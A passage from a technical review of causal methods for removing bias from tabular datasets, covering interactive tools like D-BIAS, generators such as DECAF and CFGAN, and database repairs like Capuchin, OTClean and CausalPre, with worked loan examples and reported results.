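Ghai and Mueller tested D-BIAS on eight graduate students and two software engineers, all volunteers. Most had studied computer science but had no background in algorithmic fairness. After a tutorial, all ten completed five tasks, which included directing edges, finding proxy variables and repairing the Adult data. The tasks had known solutions and a moderator was available to help, so the study did not test whether people can judge an unfamiliar graph on their own.

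Each volunteer also used a rival tool with a single button for removing bias. This tool ran no debiasing algorithm and, after a short artificial delay, displayed the best scores D-BIAS had achieved. The volunteers rated D-BIAS higher for trust, accountability and interpretability, but found it harder to use and more mentally demanding. All these differences were statistically significant.

Giving both tools the same scores was a sensible way to isolate the effect of the interface, but it means the study cannot show whether repairs by hand are better than those of a real automated method. Volunteers also answered accountability questions about whether they felt responsible for the result. One said, "It feels like I have a say," though people can feel this way about a bad repair too.

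*FairPlay* (Behzad, Singh and colleagues, 2025), the direct successor to D-BIAS, turns the repair into a negotiation. In each game, five players took turns adjusting edge weights in the simulated hiring data, in the roles of employer, manager, co-worker, hiring agency and union representative. They could not add or reverse edges, but they could effectively delete one by setting its weight to −100%. The game ended only when all five accepted the graph.

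All four groups agreed within two to five rounds. They greatly weakened many edges, especially those from age, race and gender, but ended with different graphs and therefore different datasets. Accuracy fell from 76% to 63% in three groups and to 69% in the fourth. Rejecting every candidate would achieve roughly 78%. The players could not see these figures while they negotiated and had no real jobs at stake. In three groups, the researchers had also assigned the players' preferences. Behzad and colleagues acknowledge that real stakeholders might be less willing to compromise.

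A larger study suggests that people outside computer science may struggle with causal graphs. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a dashboard on 35 human-resources employees and 35 job seekers. One page had a causal graph, but changing it did not alter the data. Only ten participants used that page for its intended task, finding which other attributes might have influenced a bias. Sixteen called the page the least helpful part of the dashboard. Of the seven who called it the most helpful, two could not read the graph correctly.

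For the dashboard as a whole, participants' ratings of their own understanding correlated only weakly with their test scores (0.26). The volunteers' favourable ratings of D-BIAS are therefore weak evidence that they understood their repairs. Verheyden and colleagues recommend building short comprehension checks into such tools.

Simpler controls are possible, but they are somewhat less precise than a causal graph. *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness* (2022) describes a prototype that lets ordinary users change the weight a loan model gives each feature. In the loan example, a user could reduce postcode's influence on approvals but could not remove race's influence on postcode.

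People may also disagree about which attributes need protection. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025), in *I think this is fair*, asked 26 people without AI expertise to assess a credit-rating model. The participants considered many features that the law does not protect and set stricter limits on unfairness than experts usually do. In D-BIAS, the list of paths depends on which attribute the user starts from, so a user who checks only race and gender will not see paths from other attributes that applicants consider unfair.

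## Generating new data from a model with severed edges

D-BIAS edits the records of real people, while other methods learn how each column arises from its causes and then generate synthetic records. If an analyst severs an edge in the trained model, the new records lack the effect that the edge carried. The best-known of these methods is DECAF, which van Breugel and colleagues built from one neural network per column.

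### How DECAF generates a record

For the loan example, DECAF would need four networks. The race network receives only random numbers. The postcode and income networks each receive race and some random numbers, and the approval network receives race, postcode, income and random numbers. In symbols, the value of column i is

xᵢ = Gᵢ(parents of xᵢ, zᵢ)

where Gᵢ is the column's network and zᵢ its random input. Each network acts as a structural equation, with zᵢ as the noise term. Unlike the linear equations in D-BIAS, it can represent interactions between causes. The random input also allows two applicants with the same race, postcode and income to receive different decisions, as they did from the real lender.

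DECAF trains the networks together as a generative adversarial network, or GAN:

1. The column networks generate a batch of records in causal order: race, then postcode and income, then approval.
2. Another network, the discriminator, receives real and generated records and estimates the probability D that each one is real.
3. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise the value of E[log D(real)] + E[log(1 − D(generated))], where E means the average over records, and adjusts the column networks to lower it.
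4. The cycle repeats, with ten updates to the discriminator for each update to the column networks.

Van Breugel, Kyono and colleagues (2021), in *Supplementary Material for “DECAF”*, prove that the generated data have the same distribution as the real data if the graph fits the data, the networks are flexible enough, and the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step. They note that real training can fall short because datasets are finite and networks have limited capacity.

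The analyst severs edges only after training. The program generates each record in the same order as before, but when it reaches a column with a severed cause, it gives that column's network a surrogate in place of the cause's true value. The record keeps the true value, and the other networks that use it still receive it. Suppose the analyst severs C→Y and the program is generating an applicant from group C=0. The postcode and income networks receive 0, the approval network receives the result of a coin flip, and the finished record shows C=0.

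### Choosing the surrogate value

Van Breugel and colleagues describe three ways to choose the surrogate. The program can draw it at random from the severed cause's overall distribution, use one fixed value for everyone, or choose the value that gives each person the most favourable outcome.

In the loan example, the most favourable value of race is always C=1, so this choice is the same as fixing C=1 for everyone. The two would differ if the lender favoured C=1 among high earners but C=0 among low earners.

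The best choice depends on whether the severed edge carried a penalty or a bonus. One lender might start from a normal approval rule and add 0.1 for applicants with C=1. Another might start from a more generous rule and subtract 0.1 for applicants with C=0. Fixing C=0 for everyone removes the first lender's bonus, and fixing C=1 removes the second lender's penalty. Both lenders would produce identical data, so the analyst needs outside knowledge to know which case applies. Drawing C at random is a compromise that gives everyone, on average, half the bonus or half the penalty.

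Van Breugel and colleagues tested this on real credit applications, to which they added discrimination by denying credit to members of one ethnic group with a chosen probability. They then severed the edge from ethnicity to approval and compared the results with the unaltered data. A random draw and a fixed value removed the added discrimination equally well, but precision, the share of predicted approvals that were correct, was lower with the random draw because it spreads the denials across all applicants instead of removing them. If half of the applicants had belonged to the targeted group and the researchers had denied credit to 80% of that group, the random draw would have given every applicant a 40% risk of an arbitrary denial.

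Surrogates can also create combinations of causes that were rare or absent in the training data. In *Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families*, Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026) make DECAF's cuts in ten generators and identify these combinations as the reason a cut can reduce data quality. In the loan example, only 4% of applicants belong to C=1 and have both an unfavoured postcode and a low income. After the cut at C→Y with a random surrogate, the approval network receives that combination for 12.5% of records, so any error it has learned for that combination affects about three times as many people. In the Adult income data, drawing marital status and family relationship separately at random could produce a husband who has never married.

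### Three sets of edges to sever

DECAF translates three definitions of fairness into lists of edges to delete. *Fairness through unawareness* requires race to make no difference to the outcome once every other column is fixed. This condition on the data is stricter than leaving out the race column. *Demographic parity* requires the outcome to be independent of race altogether. *Conditional fairness* requires this independence only once the admissible variables are fixed.

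The next table shows the result of applying each definition to the loan example, using random surrogates and treating income as the admissible variable. The last column gives the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which measures how well the new approval rule predicts the lender's original decisions.

| Definition | Edges severed | New approval rule | Gap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0.1 + 0.1C + 0.3Z + 0.4I | 0.33 | 0.82 |
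| fairness through unawareness | C→Y | 0.15 + 0.3Z + 0.4I | 0.23 | 0.81 |
| conditional fairness | C→Y, Z→Y | 0.315 + 0.4I | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| demographic parity | C→Y, Z→Y, I→Y | 0.515 | 0 | 0.50 |

Demographic parity makes approval random in this example, because race affects every variable the lender considers. If the lender also considered a variable unrelated to race, the edge from that variable to approval would remain, and the new approvals would still be partly predictable.

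DECAF severs Z→Y rather than C→Z, so in the new file postcodes still depend on race, but approvals no longer depend on postcode. A model trained on the file therefore learns not to use postcode. This matters because real applicants' postcodes will still depend on their race.

The full rules also cover graphs in which the outcome affects other columns. Suppose the bank sets higher overdraft limits for members of racial group C=1 and for customers whose loans it approved. A member of C=0 with a high limit is then especially likely to have had a loan approved. A model given the limit could therefore use race to predict approval even after the analyst deletes C→Y. For fairness through unawareness, the analyst must also sever one of the two edges into the overdraft limit.

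For demographic parity and conditional fairness, the analyst must search the outcome's Markov boundary, the smallest set of columns that, once known, makes all the others useless for predicting the outcome. The boundary consists of the outcome's causes, its effects, and the other causes of those effects. For demographic parity, the analyst severs every edge between the outcome and a boundary column correlated with race. Conditional fairness limits this to columns that remain correlated with race when the admissible variables are held fixed.

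These rules sever edges to remove any correlation, including spurious ones. In Zhang and Bareinboim's example of the company that hires solely on education, religion has no effect on hiring, so someone who objects only to causal paths would sever nothing. DECAF's rule for demographic parity would sever the edge from education to hiring, because education is correlated with religion, and the generated records would show the company hiring people at random. Van Breugel and colleagues list alternative rules based on causal paths, which usually sever fewer edges. This procedure cannot enforce fairness definitions that depend on a model's errors, such as equal error rates, because the errors do not exist until someone trains a model on the data.

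### DECAF on the Adult data

Van Breugel and colleagues tested the three cuts on the Adult data with sex as the protected attribute. They treated occupation, working hours, type of employer and education as admissible. For conditional fairness, they severed the edges to income from sex, marital status and family relationship. For demographic parity, they also severed the edges to income from the four admissible columns.

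A neural network was trained on each generated dataset and tested on 2,000 held-out real records. The direct gap in the table is how much the network's predictions change when only the person's sex changes. FairGAN, an earlier generator, uses no causal graph and tries to remove all information about sex.

| Training data | AUROC | Direct gap | Demographic-parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| original records | 0.807 | 0.116 | 0.180 |
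| DECAF, nothing severed | 0.781 | 0.152 | 0.198 |
| DECAF, direct edge severed | 0.765 | 0.004 | 0.054 |
| DECAF, conditional fairness | 0.769 | 0.003 | 0.039 |
| DECAF, demographic parity | 0.672 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| DECAF, sex column dropped before training | 0.769 | 0 | 0.044 |
| FairGAN | 0.766 | 0.009 | 0.097 |

Replacing the real records with generated ones lowered the AUROC by 0.026, more than either of the two milder cuts then lowered it further. The cut for demographic parity lowered it much more. That drop was still smaller than in the loan example, because columns that sex does not affect, such as age, could still influence income.

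The gap of 0.054 after severing only the direct edge is surprising. Zhang and colleagues had found that nearly all the effect they measured on Adult passed through marital status, and DECAF used a graph from their work, so severing the direct edge should have left most of the gap in place. In Golob and colleagues' experiments on Adult, severing this edge reduced the gap by an average of 0.02 or less in each of the four families of generator.

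DECAF's result seems to have been different because the model learned to send most of the effect along the direct edge. In the table, the direct gap with nothing severed was 0.152 out of 0.198. Sex, marital status and family relationship are closely correlated in this dataset, which makes it hard for a neural network to separate their effects. Dropping the sex column before training left a similar gap of 0.044, so the experiment does not show that severing the direct edge reduces the gap more than dropping the column does.

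*[Re] Replication Study of DECAF* reproduced most of the data-quality results on Adult. Its fairness results followed the same general pattern as the original ones, but the numbers were not comparable. The published code was incomplete, so the replicators wrote or rewrote large parts of it. They could not reproduce the separate experiment with added discrimination in credit approvals, but they had changed its set-up considerably.

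### Wrong graphs and hidden causes

Van Breugel and colleagues also used the credit data to test DECAF with a faulty graph. Their graph had 40 edges. They removed up to 12 at random, added up to 25 or reversed up to 10, and ran each version ten times. Removing edges lowered the quality of the generated data, since the networks could no longer reproduce the relationships those edges represented. Adding or reversing edges had little effect on quality. The debiasing cuts still reduced discrimination in every version.

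This test was easier than it sounds because the added discrimination ran directly from ethnicity to approval, not through a neutral variable. The researchers also avoided adding edges that would create new indirect paths from ethnicity. In the loan example, the damaging mistakes were a missing or reversed edge between race and postcode, which hid an unfair path from the analyst. A dataset with mostly direct discrimination gives little information about such mistakes.

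To test the effect of a hidden common cause, the researchers deleted education level from both the credit data and the graph. DECAF reduced the gaps about as much as FairGAN did, and its data were considerably more useful for prediction. But the researchers tested only one missing variable and did not report how strongly education affected approval. In the loan example with unrecorded inherited wealth, deleting an edge doubled the approval gap.

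### Newer models for each column

Models other than GANs can also generate surrogate values. *TabSCM* (Jacob, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2026) uses a different method for each kind of column. For a column with no causes, it draws values from the column's observed distribution. For a numerical column with causes, it trains a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a plausible value remains. For a categorical column with causes, it uses a series of decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the previous ones.

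These models learn directly from the real values of each column and its causes, so they need no discriminator. On seven datasets, TabSCM matched or outperformed leading generators on data quality, and it ran up to 583 times faster than generators that use diffusion for the whole record. Jacob and colleagues use the graph to simulate interventions, but to sever an edge, the program would only have to give one column's model a surrogate for the cause's value.

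### CFGAN: two generators with shared weights

*Achieving Causal Fairness through Generative Adversarial Networks* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes an older system, CFGAN, that enforces fairness during training. CFGAN has two generators, each with one network per column. The generators share their weights and random inputs, so each can produce its own version of the same simulated person.

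One generator imitates the real data, and a discriminator compares its records with real ones. The other generates each person twice, once with the protected attribute set to 1 and once with it set to 0. A second discriminator tries to tell from the outcome alone which setting produced it. Training lowers the combined objective

J₁ + λJ₂

where J₁ measures how well the first discriminator can recognize generated records, J₂ measures how well the second can recognize the setting, and λ sets the importance of fairness relative to realism. Once the second discriminator can only guess, the protected attribute no longer affects the outcome. Because the generators share weights, the first one's records are then fair by the same measure.

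CFGAN can target selected paths. To remove the effect through postcode in the loan example, the second generator would change the race given to the postcode network but always give the approval and income networks C=0. For effects within a subgroup, CFGAN uses only the random inputs that produce members of that subgroup in the first generator.

Xu and colleagues tested CFGAN on the Adult dataset after reducing every column to two values. The quadratic programme in the table is Zhang and colleagues' method, and CausalGAN is a similar generator without the fairness constraint. The indirect effect is through marital status.

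| Data | Total effect of sex | Indirect effect | Chi-squared | Random-forest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 0.194 | 0.175 | 0 | 0.818 |
| CausalGAN | 0.172 | 0.151 | 14,482 | 0.814 |
| FairGAN | 0.002 | 0.013 | 41,931 | 0.808 |
| quadratic programme | not reported | 0.024 | 12,468 | 0.808 |
| CFGAN, total effect | 0.010 | not reported | 14,566 | 0.813 |
| CFGAN, indirect effect | not reported | 0.003 | 19,724 | 0.802 |

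CFGAN nearly eliminated the total effect and distorted the data almost no more than CausalGAN did, which suggests that the distortion came mainly from generating new data rather than from the fairness constraint. For the indirect effect, the quadratic programme distorted the data less but left more of the effect in place. As in the D-BIAS results, accuracy is not very informative here because most people in Adult have low incomes.

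CFGAN controls the size of an effect but not how the effect disappears. It would allow a lender to use race explicitly, as long as a bonus for C=0 exactly offset the advantages of C=1. Like the quadratic programme, its version for indirect effects could leave postcode with its full influence on applicants from C=1. Severing Z→Y in DECAF removes that influence for both groups. DECAF can also switch between definitions without retraining, whereas CFGAN must be retrained for each.

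### Bayesian networks and graphs that penalize unfair paths

When the data has few columns and categories, probability tables can replace neural networks. A causal graph with one such table per variable is a Bayesian network, and the table at the start of the loan example defines such a network. *FLAI*, by González, provides a Python library that learns a Bayesian network, removes edges involving the protected attributes, adjusts the remaining tables and samples a new dataset.

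In the library's demonstration, 72% of the privileged sex and 66% of the other received the favourable outcome before the repair. Afterwards, the rate was 70% for both, and it was also equal across age groups. The repair also changed the makeup of the population, which severing an edge into the outcome does not require. The less privileged sex rose from 31% of the records to 50%, and the less privileged age group from 19% to 50%.

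A model trained on the repaired data had gaps of less than half a percentage point for both sex and age. But it predicted the favourable outcome for 97% of people and was 70% accurate, no better than predicting that outcome for everyone. A model that predicts the favourable outcome for nearly everyone will have small gaps whether or not the repair worked.

*From Fair Graphs to Fair Data* (2025) makes the repair earlier, while the algorithm is learning the graph. It adds a fairness penalty to the fit score, so that the search favours graphs with fewer discriminatory paths, and then generates data from the best-scoring graph. The main difficulty is that search algorithms change one edge at a time, while the fairness of a path depends on the whole graph. In experiments, the method reportedly improved fairness while keeping predictive performance competitive.

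Leaving an edge out of the graph differs from severing it in a trained model. If a program omits C→Y and estimates the approval table from the original data, the estimated effects of postcode and income will include part of the effect of race, as happens when an analyst drops the race column. A penalized search could therefore find a graph that has no unfair path but generates data that still contain some of the discrimination.

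The penalty also makes the graph harder to interpret. A missing edge could mean that the data show no effect, or that the search excluded a real effect as unfair. Someone auditing the lender would need the graph from before the penalty was applied.

### Language models as generators

*FairCauseSyn* (Nagesh, Wang and Rahmani, 2025) generates tabular data by prompting a language model with examples from real records. A program checks each batch for fairness and similarity to the original data. If a batch fails, the program revises the prompt and tries again. This method severs no edges, so the fairness of the data depends entirely on what the checks measure.

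They tested it on the heart-failure records described earlier, with sex as the protected attribute and death as the outcome. The direct effect of sex was −0.048 in the real data and −0.043 in the synthetic data, so about 90% of it remained. The indirect effect shrank from −0.047 to almost zero. Under the study's sign convention, the direct and indirect effects had nearly cancelled out in the real data, so removing the indirect effect widened the overall gap from −0.012 to −0.049. Both gaps are smaller than their standard deviations, so the change could be due to chance.

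The study's main result is a 70% reduction in bias, measured as the direct effect of sex on a model's predictions. With FairAdapt, a separate method designed to make predictions causally fair, that effect was −0.007 after training on real data and −0.002 after training on synthetic data. Without FairAdapt, the effect was larger in magnitude with synthetic data (−0.029) than with real data (0.006). The study is therefore weak evidence that a language model can remove discrimination from a dataset through prompting alone.

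Okanović and colleagues give the language model a smaller role in their newer system, CFG. An ordinary statistical model learns the relevant columns from survey data, FairAdapt removes the effects that the analyst has rejected, and the program samples a record from the result. The program then uses the language model only to turn that record into a story, checks that the story contains the right values, and prompts the model again if it doesn't.

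FairAdapt works through the columns in causal order and preserves each person's rank. Suppose the analyst removes every effect of sex, with men as the reference group. A woman who earns more than 70% of comparable women receives the salary of a man who earns more than 70% of comparable men. This is similar to using a fixed surrogate, except that people keep their relative positions.

Removing every effect in this way severs the edges that leave the protected attribute, whereas DECAF severs edges that enter the outcome. If everyone in the loan example were treated as a member of C=0, 30% of each group would have a favoured postcode, 40% would have a high income and 35% would be approved. Approvals would still depend on postcode and income, rather than being assigned at random as they are when DECAF enforces demographic parity.

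Okanović and colleagues tested CFG with four language models on three US surveys and one simulated population. When they removed all direct, indirect and spurious effects, the confidence interval for the remaining gap included zero in all 20 combinations of model and outcome. With no effects removed, CFG's stories reproduced the effects in the population more accurately than stories from prompting alone, even when the prompt contained the relevant probabilities.

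CFG can also generate the protected attribute from the other columns. For example, an analyst might supply an applicant's age, education and salary and have CFG generate the applicant's sex. If the analyst has removed every effect of sex, the result depends only on background variables such as age, so a high salary does not make CFG more likely to generate "male".

The analyst can exempt paths through admissible variables. CFG's basic guarantee then requires that if the protected attribute affects a cause of an admissible variable, that cause is admissible too. If postcode affects income in the loan example, an analyst who accepts income must also accept postcode or make stronger assumptions about how the two are related. With DECAF, the analyst can accept income and reject postcode by severing Z→Y, but postcode's effect on income remains in the data.

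## Repairing a dataset without a known causal graph

Generators like DECAF need a causal graph before anyone can delete an edge, and graphs learned from real records often conflict. Database researchers have developed repair methods that require less causal knowledge. The user names the protected attribute, the outcome and the admissible variables, and a program changes the data until they pass a statistical test. The program treats all other variables as inadmissible.

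### Turning a deletion into a constraint

Suppose an analyst deletes C→Y and Z→Y from the loan example. Income is then the only remaining cause of approval, so among applicants with the same income, race and postcode carry no information about who gets a loan. Statisticians call this conditional independence and write it as

Y ⊥ (C, Z) | I

Anyone can check this constraint by comparing approval rates, without knowing which arrows in the causal graph produced them. The original loan data violate it because, among high earners, the lender approves 50% of C=0 applicants in unfavoured postcodes and 90% of C=1 applicants in favoured ones.

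More than one repair satisfies the constraint. Severing both edges with random surrogates gives the approval rule 0.315 + 0.4I. Another repair gives all applicants the average approval rate for their income in the original file, which is 29% for low earners and 74% for high earners. These rates differ by 45 points instead of 40 because high earners more often belong to C=1 and live in favoured postcodes. The approval gap is therefore 0.09 instead of 0.08, and a model trained on income alone also has a gap of 0.09. The constraint cannot detect the extra 0.01 of discrimination because it only compares people with the same income.

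### Justifiable fairness

Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Interventional Fairness*, connect this constraint to causal paths. They start from a set of variables K and call a decision rule K-fair if, while an intervention holds K fixed, changing the protected attribute makes no difference to the decisions O:

P(O=o | do(C=0), do(K=k)) = P(O=o | do(C=1), do(K=k))

This must hold for every decision o and every value k. A rule has *justifiable fairness* if it is K-fair for every set K that contains all the admissible variables.

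Checking only the admissible variables would miss effects that cancel out. For example, a lender might use the approval rule 0.2 − 0.15C + 0.3Z + 0.4I, where C is group membership, Z is postcode and I is income. With income held fixed, members of C=1 lose 0.15 directly and gain 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 through their postcodes. The rule is therefore K-fair when K contains only income. It is not K-fair when K also contains postcode, because holding postcode fixed removes the gain that offset the direct penalty.

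Salimi and colleagues prove that a rule is justifiably fair if every directed path from the protected attribute to the outcome passes through an admissible variable. Holding the admissible variables fixed removes all arrows into them, which breaks every such path. The converse also holds if the data are faithful to the graph. In the loan graph, C→I→Y passes through income, which is admissible, but C→Y and C→Z→Y contain no admissible variable.

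They also prove that if the training data satisfy the conditional-independence constraint, any "reasonable" model trained on that data is justifiably fair. A reasonable model is one whose predictions match the probabilities in its training data. The proof assumes that some causal graph is compatible with the data, but the repair doesn't require knowing which one.

Two invented colleges show how this definition differs from simpler comparisons. The table gives the number of applicants admitted, and department is the admissible variable.

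| College | Men, dept. A | Women, dept. A | Men, dept. B | Women, dept. B | All men | All women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 16 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 16 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 32 of 100 | 32 of 100 |
| II | 10 of 10 | 40 of 50 | 40 of 90 | 10 of 50 | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |

College I admits people based on their hobbies, which match gender exactly in this example. It admits men and women at equal overall rates, but it is not justifiably fair. College II admits people based only on their qualifications. Its admission rates for men and women differ within each department because qualified men and women chose departments differently. College II is still justifiably fair because gender can affect admission only through department.

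### Capuchin: inserting and deleting rows

Salimi and colleagues built Capuchin, a system that enforces the constraint on training data. One of their small examples, relabelled here in loan terms, has seven high-income applicants. The table shows the applicants' files before and after three kinds of repair.

| Version | Favoured, approved | Favoured, rejected | Unfavoured, approved | Unfavoured, rejected | Approval rate by postcode |
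|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 40% and 0% |
| rows inserted and deleted | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% in both |
| matrix factorisation | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 33% in both |
| independent coupling | 1.43 | 3.57 | 0.57 | 1.43 | 29% in both |

The first repair uses a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical rules. Each possible row gets one such value, which is true if the row is in the repaired file. The rules are of two kinds:

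- **Hard rules** express independence. If the file has an approved applicant from a favoured postcode and a rejected one from an unfavoured postcode, it must also have an approved applicant from an unfavoured postcode.
- **Soft rules** ask the solver to keep each original row and to leave out each new one. Breaking one costs a point.

The solver must satisfy every hard rule and break as few soft ones as it can. The repair in the table deletes one rejected applicant from each postcode and inserts an approved applicant from the unfavoured postcode. A repair with fewer changes is not always better. Deleting the two approvals would also satisfy the constraint, with two changes instead of three, but nobody left in the file would get a loan.

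Capuchin handles duplicate rows by numbering the copies and attaching the number to the postcode. A serious side effect is that each numbered postcode must appear once with every outcome that remains in the file, which makes approvals and rejections equally common. Enforced strictly on the full loan data, this rule would give high and low earners the same 50% approval rate. Attaching the numbers to the outcome instead would avoid that, but it would make all remaining combinations of race and postcode equally common. Salimi and colleagues limited the damage by tuning the solver to satisfy the constraint only approximately.

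Matrix factorisation treats the counts as a grid with one row per postcode and one column per outcome. Postcode and outcome are independent if one row is a multiple of the other. The program looks for one number per postcode and one per outcome whose products come closest to the original counts. Here the best numbers are 2 and 1 for the favoured and unfavoured postcodes, and 0.8 and 1.6 for approval and rejection. Their products are the fractional counts in the table, which the program uses as relative frequencies.

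Independent coupling is simpler. It replaces each count with its row total times its column total, divided by the number of applicants, so the count of approved applicants from the unfavoured postcode becomes 2 × 2 / 7 = 0.57. It preserves the number of applicants in each postcode and the total number of approvals. On the full loan data, it would produce the averaged approval rates of 29% and 74%.

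Salimi and colleagues measured discrimination with the ratio of observational discrimination (ROD), which compares the two groups' odds of a positive prediction among people with the same admissible values. A ratio of 1 means no difference. In the loan example, the odds are 0.84 to 0.16 for high earners in C=1 and 0.59 to 0.41 for those in C=0, a ratio of about 3.6.

On the Adult income data, with marital status as the inadmissible variable, a partial repair with the solver removed almost half of the discrimination and lowered accuracy by one percentage point. The repairs reduced discrimination about as much as dropping the sex and marital-status columns did, but with much higher accuracy. Salimi and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to enforcing the constraint only approximately, which leaves the repair incomplete. They also point out that the dataset is flawed because its income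 column gives household income for married people, and more of the men are married.

### OTClean: moving the data as little as possible

Capuchin's solver gives every inserted or deleted row the same penalty. *OTClean* (Pirhadi, Moslemi and colleagues, 2024) lets the user set a penalty for changing one record into another, then searches for the set of changes that satisfies a constraint with the lowest total penalty. It uses optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the lowest total penalty.

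The program may need to treat identical records differently. Suppose a file has one approved and one rejected applicant from a favoured postcode, and two rejected applicants from an unfavoured one. Changing one of the last two rejections to an approval would make postcode and outcome independent. A fixed rule can't do this, because it would change both identical records or neither. OTClean gives each of the two a 50% chance of changing. In a large file, about half of such records change, and postcode and outcome are nearly independent.

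Finding the exact optimum is too slow for large problems, so the fast version alternates between two steps. It finds a way to move the data, with little change, towards a target distribution that satisfies the constraint. It then replaces the target with the distribution closest to the result that also satisfies the constraint. Pirhadi and colleagues prove that this process converges, though not necessarily to the repair that changes the data least.

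OTClean's fairness constraint differs from Capuchin's. It requires the inadmissible variables to be independent of the protected attribute at each value of the admissible ones, and OTClean changes only the inadmissible variables to meet it. In the loan example, it would rewrite postcodes and leave approvals unchanged, which resembles deleting C→Z. The analyst then trains a model without the race column, and must rewrite new applicants' postcodes in the same way before giving them to the model.

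The minimum-cost repair of the loan data would change 20% of the postcodes. Most high earners belong to C=1, so the repair equalises that income level by changing some C=0 high earners' postcodes to favoured ones. Most low earners belong to C=0, so at that level it changes some C=1 applicants' postcodes from favoured to unfavoured. The share of high earners with a favoured postcode rises from 60% to 80%, while the share of low earners with one falls from 50% to 30%. The repair breaks the connection between race and postcode at each income level, but makes postcode a much better guide to income. A user could discourage this stronger link to income only by choosing a different cost function.

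On Adult and COMPAS, models trained after OTClean's repair predicted better than those trained after Capuchin's, with equal or less discrimination. OTClean's repair was slower, taking about 20 minutes on Adult, compared with about one minute for matrix factorisation and 12 minutes for the solver. OTClean handles one constraint at a time and works only with columns that have a limited number of distinct values, so the user must first group quantities such as age into ranges.

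### PreFair: fairness with differential privacy

A bank may want to share a synthetic version of its loan files without exposing any customer. Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can change the probability of any output, usually by adding random noise to the statistics used to generate the synthetic data. *Evaluating the Fairness Impact of Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2022) tested four private generators and found that three of them frequently made the resulting predictions less fair. Predictions tended to be less fair when the synthetic data contained a smaller share of minority groups.

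In *PreFair*, Pujol, Gilad and Machanavajjhala (2023) add justifiable fairness to private data generation. They show that finding the best private and fair dataset is computationally intractable in general, and give algorithms that are optimal under certain assumptions. In their experiments, PreFair's data were significantly fairer than data from leading private generators and remained faithful to the original records.

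### CausalPre: rebuilding the outcome from fair columns

Capuchin and OTClean require a lot of computation as the number of columns grows. CausalPre, by Zheng and colleagues, avoids much of this computation by breaking the dataset into small groups of columns. The user sorts the columns into protected attributes, inadmissible variables, admissible variables, the outcome, and "additional" variables, which are unrelated to the protected attributes. The admissible and additional variables together are the fair columns.

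The target distribution is

P_fair = P(all columns except Y) × P(Y | fair columns)

The repaired data differs from the original only in the rule for the outcome. Race can still affect postcode and income as it did before, so nobody needs to know the arrows between those columns. Zheng and colleagues also avoid working out which fair columns cause the outcome by allowing any of them to influence it, reasoning that an unnecessary arrow from a fair column does no harm. In the loan example, this rule produces the averaged approval rates of 29% and 74%, so a little discrimination remains tied to income.

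The first factor is hard to estimate directly. Twenty columns with ten values each have 10²⁰ possible combinations, far more than any file has records. CausalPre approximates the distribution with overlapping groups of columns:

1. Measure how much each pair of columns reveals about each other, a quantity called mutual information.
2. Start the groups from weakly related columns, then add each remaining column to the group it is most strongly related to, up to a size limit.
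3. Extend the groups with columns from one another so that they overlap. The overlaps must connect the groups without forming a loop.
4. Make one more group from the outcome and the fair columns most strongly related to it.
5. Generate new records one group at a time, using the values already generated for the overlapping columns. The outcome comes last.

With six columns, the groups might be {V₁, V₂}, {V₁, V₃, V₄} and {V₄, V₅, V₆}. The approximation is then

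P(V₁, …, V₆) ≈ P(V₁, V₂) × P(V₃, V₄ | V₁) × P(V₅, V₆ | V₄)

This preserves relationships within each group. A relationship between V₂ and V₃ survives only to the extent that V₁ explains it. Finding the best groups is intractable, so the steps above are a shortcut.

A variant called CausalPre+ mixes the fair distribution with the original one:

P_mixed = α × P_fair + (1 − α) × P_original

The user sets α between 0 and 1, where 1 gives the full repair. In the loan example, α = 0.9 leaves race with a direct weight of 0.01 and postcode with a weight of 0.03. The approval gap is 0.9 × 0.09 + 0.1 × 0.33 = 0.114.

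### How CausalPre performed

Zheng and colleagues repaired only the training records and tested logistic regression, random forests and neural networks on unmodified records. They measured predictive performance by the area under the curve (AUC) and discrimination by ROD, converted to a scale where 0 means no discrimination.

| Dataset | Records | Columns | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 32,561 | 13 | AUC 1.67% higher on average than with Capuchin's matrix factorisation, and similar or less discrimination |
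| COMPAS | 6,130 | 8 | less discrimination than with OTClean, but lower AUC than with its original version |
| Census-KDD | 196,130 | 28 | discrimination down 77% for logistic regression, 69% for random forests and 59% for neural networks, with AUC losses under 0.7% |

The Census-KDD results are the most impressive, and the repair took less than two minutes. The small loss of AUC suggests that the fair columns contained most of the information needed to predict the outcome. A dataset with fewer good predictors would probably lose more AUC. Zheng and colleagues suggest that discrimination fell less for neural networks because stronger models pick up more detailed correlations, including spurious ones.

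OTClean ran out of memory on Adult and Census-KDD, on a machine with 256 gigabytes. Pirhadi and colleagues had repaired Adult successfully with only six columns in the constraint, so the failure on Adult reflects how OTClean's memory use grows with the number of columns.

On COMPAS, CausalPre+ worked well with α set to 0.83 for one kind of model and 0.95 for the other two. Adjusting α for each model loses the advantage of repairing the data only once. On Adult and Census-KDD, adjusting α helped less, and some discrimination could remain even with α set to 0.99.

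Zheng and colleagues measured distortion by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and repaired data, which is zero when the two distributions match. On the Adult dataset, CausalPre's divergence was over 50% lower than with Capuchin's matrix factorisation and over 70% lower than with Capuchin's solver. Zheng and colleagues also used each method to repair 50,000 simulated records whose six-variable causal graph was known, then estimated a new graph from each result. Only CausalPre preserved all the fair relationships and removed all the unfair ones.

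The largest test used 60 million simulated records with 10 to 70 columns. CausalPre's running time and memory use rose steadily with the number of columns. Matrix factorisation ran out of memory at 20 columns, and the other methods could not finish even the smallest dataset. CausalPre kept more than 99% of the original predictive performance and cut discrimination by more than half at every size.

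### What these methods still assume

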